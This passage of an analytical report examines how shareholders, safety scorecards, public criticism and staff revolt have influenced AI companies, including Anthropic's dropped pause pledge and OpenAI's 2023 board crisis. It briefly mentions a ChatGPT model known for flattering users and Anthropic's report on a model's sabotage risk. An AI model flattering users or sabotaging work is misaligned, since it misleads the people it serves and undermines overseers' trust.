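Shareholders who want more caution can also submit proposals for a vote at a company's annual meeting. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Shareholder AI activism* describes campaigns by large investors such as the Church of England to make technology companies adopt more responsible AI policies. Shareholders usually propose a report or a change in oversight, and most proposals are advisory, so a board may legally ignore one that passes.

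| Annual meeting | Request | Approximate support |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on AI and misinformation | 21% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | Board committee on AI risks | 10% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on AI and misinformation | 17% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on AI and misinformation | 18% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on how it obtains data for AI | 36% |

The Oxford Internet Institute attributes the defeat of such campaigns to technology companies' unusual governance. This is a good explanation for Meta and Alphabet, whose founders hold shares with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta, so a proposal he opposes will fail even if every other shareholder supports it. Support among the other shareholders is roughly:

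total support ÷ (1 − founders' share of the vote)

A shareholder proposal can lose heavily even when shareholders other than the founders are almost evenly split. At Meta, dividing the 17% support by the 39% of votes that Mark Zuckerberg doesn't control puts support among other shareholders at about 44%. This assumes that everyone voted, which is unlikely. If the other shareholders cast only four-fifths of their votes, about half of the votes they cast were in favour. At Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about 51% of the votes, the simple calculation gives 37%.

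Each share has one vote at Microsoft and Amazon, so founders' votes can't explain the results there. Most investors voted no. Some may have thought the companies were already doing enough, and others may have thought managers should decide. The 36% vote at Microsoft was on a report about data, which involves copyright and privacy, so it is weak evidence that shareholders wanted the company to test its models for longer.

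Even when a company later does what a proposal asked, the vote may not be the reason. Microsoft published its first report on responsible AI in May 2024, five months after 21% of votes had favoured a report on misinformation. But it had already promised the White House in July 2023 to publish such a report every year. None of the five proposals asked a company to delay a model, so the results are weak evidence of how investors would vote on a delay that reduced profits.

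### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus had described the powers of the trust and the founders, so buyers knew that the directors could accept lower profits for the company's public purpose, for instance by delaying a model, and that shareholders would have little power to stop them. Investors who disliked this arrangement could offer less or not buy, so the flotation price of $83 should already have reflected their doubts.

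Anthropic's shares had slipped below their flotation price by 24 November and closed the next day at $82.80, 20 cents below it, according to The Korea Daily's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei — Defends AI Safety Amid Stock Slump* (2026). Newly floated shares often rise at once, so this was a disappointing first week, but it was weak evidence of what investors thought about safety.

Several other things could have caused the fall. AI shares were already dropping in the days before the flotation, when Associated Press' *Wall Street shakes again as Nvidia and other jittery AI stocks swing* (2026) reported widespread losses. They remained weak afterwards, according to The Korea Daily. Anthropic was also in a public argument over a report that many of its staff wanted to hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Meta's chief AI officer used the report to attack the company. Around 100 people protested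 outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the flotation.

Anthropic's November pause in releasing new advanced models is unlikely to have caused the fall in its share price. The Korea Daily describes a post Amodei wrote on 25 November, about human control of AI, as his first public statement since the flotation. If that is right, he announced the pause either before the shares began trading, in which case the $83 price should have reflected it, or after they had fallen below that price.

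An ordinary event study can't settle the matter, because Anthropic's shares had no history from which to estimate α and β. Researchers could use a β from similar companies, but they would have to choose among chip makers, software companies and the owners of large data centres, whose shares had moved in opposite directions in September. Anthropic's later share price will also be hard to interpret, because AI shares fell sharply again on 4 December (Choe, 2026, *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks*).

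Anthropic announced the pause the same month it went public, when it had more reason than usual to please investors, so the timing is more revealing than the share price. Concern about the share price did not prevent the announcement, although the founders' voting control and the pause's limited scope made it less risky.

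## Public scorecards and written safety promises

Outsiders rarely see how an AI company handles a dangerous model, so several groups grade what the companies promise and publish. The Future of Life Institute publishes its *AI Safety Index* (2026) to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". If grades change what companies do, companies should fix the faults that graders point out, and sooner than they otherwise would have.

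### Promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on AI testing, security and openness. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, August 2025) examines whether the companies kept them.

The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own words. The commitment to research AI's risks to society, for example, became four questions, including whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams. A company scored 1 if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

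OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%). Apple, which signed at least ten months after the others, scored lowest, with four (13.3%). The average was 53.3%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and the average was about 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and a top score of two-thirds, the average can't be above 20.8%.) They did next worst on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34.4%. All sixteen described what their models could do, which also helps market the models.

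A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. It may have good security that it prefers not to describe, and most of the commitments did not require it to publish anything. The scoring also favors established companies that are used to writing safety documents. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, took the top six places, and the Forum had published guidance partly to help companies meet such commitments.

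Wang and colleagues graded the companies only once, so their scores can't show whether the grading or the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0% and the next eight averaged 44.6%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better.

### Grading the safety frameworks

A company can keep all its promises if it promises very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (December 2025) examined how much twelve companies' frameworks committed them to. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, based on risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

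Although these standards are demanding for a young industry, most companies could score much higher by adopting practices their peers already use. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. The gap was widest in governance, where the best existing practices would earn 75% and the median score was 20%. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, although appointing one doesn't require a scientific breakthrough.

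In many frameworks, companies also left themselves free to decide later, either by writing that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development or by measuring their risks against those their competitors were taking. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. They graded only the documents, however, so a company could score well with a framework it ignored.

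### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has graded companies four times, so its index comes closest to a before-and-after test. A panel of experts reads a file of evidence on each company and gives it grades in six areas, which the institute averages. The first edition, in December 2024, gave Anthropic a C, failed Meta and gave the other four companies D+ or lower, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Hardin (2025), in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, reported "incremental progress" at some companies by the following July. The third and fourth editions gave these overall grades:

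| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 score (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose. The letter grades exaggerate some of these changes, since OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points and Meta reached a D+ by the same margin. The scores of xAI and DeepSeek fell much further. Part of the declines may be due to changes in the grading, because the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military work, and the panel had a new member.

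Meta had no safety framework when it received its first failing grade on the index, and it published one two months later. The grade may not have prompted this, because Meta had already promised at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a framework by February 2025, and it met that deadline.

By July 2026 Meta had published a more detailed framework and was offering rewards for reports of flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute notes that several companies expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. Meta had also answered the institute's survey for the first time. Answering is one of the 37 indicators in the institute's index, so a company can raise its grade slightly by responding.

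Whistleblowing policies are a more promising example. The July 2025 edition of the index criticised companies for keeping these policies private, and only OpenAI had published its policy in full. By March 2026 Anthropic had published its policy for reporting breaches of its safety rules and protecting the staff who report them. The index may have helped, but since January a new California law had also required large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers.

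In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, says the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that companies' answers show "that they care". People inside the companies could better judge whether it has had that effect. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered the winter 2025 survey. Five also answered the next one, this time including Meta but not xAI. xAI had answered all the earlier surveys, so repeated grading did not keep it cooperating.

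A company can also reject the graders' standards. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers who release their models' weights and let customers choose the safety controls. Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several of the panel's experts share its concerns. A company has less reason to fear a bad grade if it expects its customers to see the index as part of a campaign.

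### Google's missing safety report

A company's response is easier to trace when critics point to one missing document than when they give an overall grade. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document describing a model's tests and limitations. Google had promised the White House to publish safety information about major new models. In early April Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, said that the release was experimental and the card would come when the model became generally available. Press reports accused Google of breaking its promises, and on 16 April it published a six-page card.

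The model became generally available on 17 June, so the card appeared two months earlier than Google had said it would. This makes it more likely that the criticism hastened publication, although Google may have changed its schedule for other reasons. The first card was thin and did not mention Google's safety framework. A fuller account of the tests came later.

The improvement seems to have lasted, since Google published a card for Gemini 3 Pro at the model's launch in November 2025. By then Google had also signed a European code of practice that requires safety reports. People had been using the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro for three weeks before they could read its card. The criticism probably affected when Google disclosed its tests, but there is no sign that it changed the tests or delayed the model.

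### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's promises moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set out what the company would do if a model needed stricter safeguards that were not ready:

- The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance.
- If those were not good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or delete the model's weights if it could not keep them secure.
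- It would pause the training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

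On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the next security standard it would have to meet. According to its record of changes, the revision excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to stop. Anthropic called the revision minor and put the standard into effect later that month.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the company's general promise to pause with a promise to delay in only two situations. Both involve a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument,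 it must match their protection and delay until it does.

Neither promise applies if rivals are close behind and one of them is careless. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in that situation, which the company considered likely enough to plan for.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added two documents. It will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a "roadmap" of nonbinding safety goals on which it will grade itself. A risk report needed outside review only if it covered a model of the kind just described and Anthropic had removed important information from the public version.

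Anthropic's main stated reason was that the least careful developers would set the pace if careful ones stopped. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon that month, but it did not cite the dispute as a reason.

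Anthropic added that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Two weeks before the change, it had said it was increasingly hard to rule out that its newest model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to argue in writing that it had the risks of misaligned models under control. Version 3.0 removed the threshold. Anthropic may have dropped a rule that was about to apply to it, but the rule may also have been too vague to use. The company did publish a report on that model's risk of sabotage.

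Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth much. The researchers who reviewed the change for GovAI were also critical at first. They thought Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding, even though it had an escape clause. They also pointed out that a real pause would have warned governments more convincingly than a report that admits high risk and defends the release anyway. But they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they preferred an open withdrawal to a promise the company would not keep.

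Anthropic made a similar argument in its defence, saying it could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. It also made some changes after the criticism. On 2 April, in response to readers' comments, it clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. On 29 April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. GovAI had complained about the narrow conditions for such reviews, though Anthropic did not say whether this prompted the change. Public criticism may therefore have led to some extra oversight, but it did not bring back the general promise to pause.

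### Better grades without better conduct

Before-and-after comparisons can credit graders with improvements that would have happened anyway. A company may fix a fault soon after a bad grade because of a new law, a rival's example or a deadline agreed earlier. A fairer test would compare how often a company fixed faults that graders had pointed out with how often it fixed similar faults they had missed. If the rates were the same, the grades probably made little difference.

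A company can also publish more without acting differently. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public information, much of it from the companies, and acknowledges that it can't independently verify what they say. A company earns credit for describing a test in detail even if its managers would have released the model whatever the result.

Grading can encourage weaker promises. Suppose a company makes 20 promises and keeps 12. An auditor who counts kept promises would give it 60%. If the company then deletes five of the eight promises it is breaking, its score rises to 80%, though its conduct is the same. Stelling and colleagues' method would catch this because it gives credit for strong commitments, but it does not measure whether the company keeps them.

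The law can create a similar incentive. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, so a precise promise is riskier than a vague one. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. There is no direct evidence that they did so to avoid fines or bad grades, and competition is enough to explain it. But the grades did little to discourage companies from weakening their pledges. Anthropic still had its C+ and first place in July 2026, five months after dropping its general promise to pause.

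But weaker promises do not always lead to less cautious conduct. In the months after it dropped the promise, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. The public had to wait until June for a successor with added safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute.

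## The dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back, and most of the directors had agreed to leave. The public knew little about the reasons at the time. Most of the people involved later had to answer questions under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, Musk v. Altman, so this is now the best-documented case of public pressure on an AI company.

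The testimony still needs careful reading. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission. Several of the people involved also had something to gain or lose. Musk owns a competing lab, and two of the main witnesses had founded AI companies. One of them, OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, still held OpenAI shares worth around $7 billion, according to CTech.

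### Five days in November

The board had six members. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the company's president and board chair, worked at OpenAI. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology. A majority could remove any director without notice or a meeting.

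Three other directors had left earlier in 2023, which made the dismissal possible. Sutskever and the three independent directors would have been one vote short of a majority on the old board of nine, but they had the four votes needed on a board of six. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with him.

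Altman learned of his dismissal on a video call that Friday, a few minutes before it took effect. OpenAI (2023) publicly gave one reason, that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board removed Brockman as chairman but wanted him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours, as did three senior researchers. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, had little warning. It nevertheless backed Murati in its first statement (O'Brien, 2023).

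On Saturday, investors including Microsoft and the investment firm Thrive Capital pressed for Altman's return. According to press reports, the board agreed in principle to resign and reinstate him, but let a deadline pass. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Sutskever said that he opposed the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic saw practical obstacles.

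Altman and Brockman returned to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati wanted to rehire them both, but the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, and dozens of employees announced that they were resigning. Overnight, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there.

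On Monday, OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated both men. Eventually, 745 of the company's 770 employees signed it, including Sutskever, who was still on the board. He now said that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal, according to *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023).

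Shear threatened to leave unless the board showed him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Late on 21 November, San Francisco time, OpenAI announced that Altman would return.

The new board had three members: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to stay. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation. According to California Insider, he later stressed in court that the outgoing board had itself rehired him and appointed its successors.

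### Whether it was a safety decision

The directors did not dismiss Altman over a particular model, and there is no sign that they planned to delay one. Shear said publicly that they had not removed him over any specific disagreement about safety. Shear had argued a few months earlier that AI development should slow sharply, but he said he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. The board's first choice for the job, Murati, already ran the company's products.

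The former directors say they had stopped trusting Altman. Toner testified that the cause was "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than any single thing. Altman rejected such descriptions in court (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). McCauley also spoke of lies and resistance to oversight, and said that senior managers had brought their own concerns to the board (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

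Some of the information the directors distrusted was about safety. According to an account by the journalist Keach Hagey, summarised in DeepLearning.AI's *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint OpenAI and Microsoft safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said that they had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched (Fortune, 2024). Shivon Zilis, another director at the time of the launch, testified that the board had expressed "extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

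Murati testified that Altman had once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board's review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether she thought he had been telling the truth, she said no. Sutskever included the episode in his 52-page memo for the independent directors, but he admitted under oath that he had heard about it only from Murati and did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

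The dismissal was a safety decision in the sense that it changed who could release or delay models. A board that may have to stop a dangerous release depends on the chief executive for much of what it knows about that release. Similarly, an airline's directors could reasonably dismiss a chief executive who misreported maintenance checks, even if they knew of no unsafe aircraft. Sutskever made a similar connection in court, saying that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe artificial general intelligence, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

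But the directors had many complaints that were not about safety, and might have dismissed Altman for those alone. Sutskever's memo accused him of setting executives against one another, and Toner complained that he had not told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund. Such complaints were not new. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation, published in the *New Yorker* in April 2026, drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI years before the dismissal to co-found Anthropic. Some directors saw the documents as proof that they could not trust Altman, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). Amodei is now a competitor, but the memos make it less likely that the directors invented their reasons after the dismissal.

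The directors may also have been protecting their majority. In October 2023, Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he and Altman had discussed whether she should leave the board, and that he had supported the idea at least once. If an ally of Altman had replaced her, the other three directors would have been one vote short of a majority.

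The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust between Altman and the old board. It found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm also concluded that the decision had not arisen from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

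The law firm and the former directors therefore agree that trust had broken down but disagree about whether safety was part of the reason. OpenAI released no written report of the investigation, so outsiders cannot tell how the lawyers assessed the disputed safety reviews. Altman recalled that new directors had received detailed oral briefings on the investigation, but someone involved disputed this to the *New Yorker*.

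### The threat to leave for Microsoft

OpenAI's founders had designed its structure to keep investors from controlling it, so the investors could not vote Altman back in. Fortune (2023) reported that investors led by Microsoft had pushed for his return and for a new board. After two days of lobbying, the board still chose Shear on Sunday night. By Tuesday night, however, Microsoft had offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and almost all of them had threatened to accept.

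This timing suggests that the employees' threat to leave mattered more than press attention. The dismissal was major international news from the first day, so the board should have given in over the weekend if attention alone could have moved it. Reports that it nearly did so on Saturday weaken this argument, but they relied on unnamed sources, and people on Altman's side had good reason to make his return seem inevitable.

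If Microsoft had not offered anyone a job, the board would have been less likely to reverse its decision, and a reversal would almost certainly have been slower. An employer taking on more than 700 people would have needed a great deal of money and computing power, and preferably the right to use OpenAI's technology. Microsoft had all three, and on Tuesday its chief technology officer promised OpenAI's employees jobs that matched their current pay. Without Microsoft, investors might have backed a new company led by Altman, but it would have taken months to obtain enough chips, which would have given the board time to make its case and find a permanent chief executive.

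The staff's threat itself was probably essential. If most employees had been willing to work for Shear, Microsoft would have hired Altman and a few colleagues while OpenAI carried on. Nobody knows how many of the 745 who signed would have left. Under the threshold model, many may have signed only because others had. But the threat could work even if the board doubted some of them. If only a third had left, OpenAI would have lost about 248 people, almost a third of its staff, probably including some of the researchers it needed most.

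Sutskever's change of mind was not enough to bring Altman back. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, and at least two of the other three, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, also had to agree. Sutskever's signature may have had more effect on the staff, who could now see that the man who had made the case against Altman no longer defended the dismissal.

Some of those who wanted Altman back had serious doubts about him or about OpenAI's approach to safety. Sutskever testified that he had reversed course because he thought the company would otherwise "be destroyed". Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, said she had signed the letter to stop the company from falling apart. Khaleej Times reported that Murati believed Altman had deceived her but wanted him to remain chief executive because, in her words, OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

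Their support for Altman is therefore poor evidence that they trusted him. They feared a collapse, and the main reason to expect one was that so many other employees were threatening to leave. Each new signature made a collapse more likely, which gave the next worried employee a better reason to sign.

### The tender offer

The staff also had money at stake. Thrive Capital was about to lead a tender offer that would let employees of the privately held company sell their shares for cash. The deal valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation early that year. Thrive suspended its investment after the dismissal and went ahead once Altman was back.

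Without the tender offer, the board would probably still have faced a revolt, because employees would still have owned shares in a company that seemed to be collapsing and would still have had Microsoft's job offers. But the revolt might have been smaller. The upcoming share sale gave employees a definite sum to lose, and so a financial reason to want Altman back whether or not they liked him.

Thrive could have weakened the revolt by promising to buy the shares regardless of who ran the company. Employees could then have sold and waited to see how Shear performed. Thrive may not have meant to pressure anyone, because any investor might hesitate to pay the agreed price for shares in a company that had just lost its chief executive and several senior researchers. Whatever Thrive intended, employees who wanted to sell would have had the same reason to support Altman.

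It is hard to tell how many people signed for the money. Sutskever said under oath that he had not been worried about losing his shares, but he was a wealthy co-founder, so his answer is weak evidence of what motivated less wealthy employees. A better test would compare employees who had shares to sell with recent recruits who had none. The final totals are almost useless for this because only 25 people did not sign, but the order of the signatures would be more informative. If the employees with the most to sell signed before colleagues of the same seniority, money was probably a strong motive.

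### The campaign from Altman's house

Altman's supporters organised much of the public campaign for his return. Farrow and Marantz report that he went home to San Francisco and assembled a group including lawyers, former employees, the communications consultant Chris Lehane and Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky. Lehane encouraged Altman to be active on social media, and Chesky sent a journalist negative information about the board. Altman reportedly told Murati that his team was looking for damaging material about her and others behind the dismissal, but he has said he does not remember this. Farrow says he and Marantz interviewed more than 100 people for the wider investigation, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*.

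Some of the campaign took place in private. According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". In public, employees answered Altman's posts with heart symbols and repeated the slogan that OpenAI was nothing without its people, so undecided colleagues could see them taking sides. Toner later said that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman, so some may have felt they had little choice.

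The board would probably have reversed its decision even without the online campaign. Brockman and the three senior researchers resigned on the first day, before the campaign had much time to persuade anyone. Microsoft could see the danger to its investment without the campaign, and the 770 employees could have organised their letter through phone calls and internal messages. But without the campaign, the letter might have attracted 500 signatures instead of 745, or arrived a week later, after Shear had time to meet the staff.

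Farrow and Marantz provide good evidence that people organised the campaign, but that isn't evidence that it changed many minds. The posts are a poor measure of public opinion because professionals helped shape the message. Most of the people who shared them did not work at OpenAI, so they could not threaten to resign.

### The board's silence

Altman's side also benefited because the board barely argued its case. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification and Shear asked for evidence, but the board never gave the public more than Friday's short statement. Hagey concludes that the directors failed to persuade the executives or the staff that Altman had to go.

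The directors had some reasons for saying so little. Most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo had come from Murati, and according to Hagey the directors did not want to reveal that she was a source. By then, she was working to undo their decision. Sutskever had sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak.

The witnesses also disagree about what Murati had wanted. According to The Star, Sutskever testified that he had discussed Altman's removal with her "for a long time". She testified that she had wanted Altman to stay. Both may be right, since someone can complain about a manager at length without wanting him dismissed. The directors appointed her without making sure that she would support them.

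On Monday, employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation with no details. If the board had described the disputed safety reviews, some employees, especially those working on safety, might have refused to sign the letter, and it might not have had the near-unanimous support that made it so alarming.

An explanation from the board would probably have made the revolt smaller, but it might not have stopped it. Murati and Sutskever knew the evidence better than almost anyone, and both still ended up supporting Altman's return. The evidence might also have looked weak in public. Sutskever admitted that he had not checked the claims with several of the people named in the memo, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". If the board had published the memo, some of those people might have disputed it within hours.

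According to Sutskever, when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Her answer was defensible given the nonprofit's mission, but it further weakened the board's position, because executives who were trying to save OpenAI had little reason to stay with a board that might accept its destruction.

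### Safety oversight after Altman's return

Sutskever, Toner and McCauley immediately left the board, and Campbell testified that their replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience". In March 2024, Altman rejoined the board and OpenAI appointed three more directors: a former head of the Gates Foundation, a former general counsel of Sony and the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. The three knew a lot about running large organisations, but none was known for work on AI safety.

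Formal oversight of safety grew in the same period. In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which allowed the board to reverse management's decisions about releases. The company had announced the team behind it in October, so the crisis was not the original reason for the framework. In May 2024, the board set up the Safety and Security Committee, which included Altman. He left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter, who had joined the board in August, became its chair. The committee's two requests to delay a release, which Kolter described at the trial, are evidence that some oversight survived the old board's departure.

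However, many of the people who had worked on safety left. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team together, resigned in May 2024. The team worked on keeping future AI systems under human control. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team and later the AGI Readiness team, where Campbell worked. She testified that the company offered members of both teams the chance to find other jobs there, but she left because she saw no opportunity to continue the work she cared about.

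The crisis may not have caused these departures. Most came at least six months afterwards, and the people who left gave other reasons. Leike said his team had struggled to get enough computing power, and Sutskever testified that he had a new idea better suited to a new company. Campbell described a shift from research to commercial products over several years. The success of ChatGPT could explain that shift without any boardroom dispute.

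The crisis probably made it harder for staff to take a complaint about the chief executive to the board. Sutskever had found three independent directors who were willing to act on his complaint, but he and two of them lost their board seats as a result. An employee with a similar complaint in 2024 would have known this, and that Altman was back on the board.

Altman later said, in a podcast interview that came up at the trial, that the board had the legal power to dismiss him but that "in practice it didn't quite work". He called this a governance failure. The company's 2025 restructuring gave the Foundation more detailed powers than the old board had, although the old board did not fail for lack of legal power. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, sees little chance of another such dismissal and thinks the new directors are putting the company under more pressure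 to deliver returns to investors.

### Spectacle, money and poor preparation

One can argue that publicity overrode the board's caution, because the merits of the dismissal had so little effect on the result. Nobody showed between Friday and Tuesday that Altman had been honest with the board, and most of the people who signed the letter had not seen the evidence against him. He was famous and had experienced publicists, and "coup" was a simpler story than a long record of incomplete answers to directors. Publicity also turned a decision about oversight into a test of loyalty in front of the whole industry. Afterwards Altman still had his job, while the directors who had tried to restrain him were gone. On this account, money may explain why employees were willing to leave, but publicity explains why almost all of them threatened to do so within about a day.

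Money and poor preparation may explain the board's defeat, which could have happened in much the same way without any public attention. Microsoft would still have wanted to protect its investment, Thrive could still have suspended the share sale, and the directors would still have lacked a chief executive whom the staff would accept. Two other candidates reportedly turned down the job before Shear took it, and the interim chief executive wanted Altman back. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. WilmerHale similarly found that the board had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company.

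Even if the directors had to act suddenly, as someone who blames spectacle could argue, they could have prepared much better without telling anyone new. Sutskever testified that he had kept his memo from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make them disappear", meaning the board's discussions. Consulting Microsoft or waiting for the share sale to close would have given Altman more time to find out and replace a director. But Murati already knew about most of the complaints, so the directors could have asked whether she would defend the decision in public. They could also have written a fuller statement in advance, with examples that did not identify their sources.

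Money and the board's poor preparation are a stronger explanation for Altman's return than public pressure, mainly because the board withstood two days of intense publicity and gave in only when the staff could leave together. The online campaign probably made the revolt larger and faster, but the board could probably have ignored the campaign if it had had a new chief executive whom the staff accepted and investors willing to complete the share sale. The same weaknesses would have exposed the directors to the same revolt if they had been planning to replace Altman with someone who wanted faster development.

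By Monday it was also unclear whether refusing to reinstate Altman was the more cautious choice. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have gone on building similar models at a company with no nonprofit board above it, and the directors could have lost nearly all their influence over Altman's work. Taking him back with an investigation and new directors at least kept that work under the nonprofit's control.

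## Protests by users and customers

AI companies' customers don't all want the same thing. In 2025 some ChatGPT users demanded the return of a model known for flattering users, and in 2026 others deleted the app over a military contract. The US military, a much larger customer than any of them, wanted Anthropic to drop two of its restrictions.

### The return of GPT-4o

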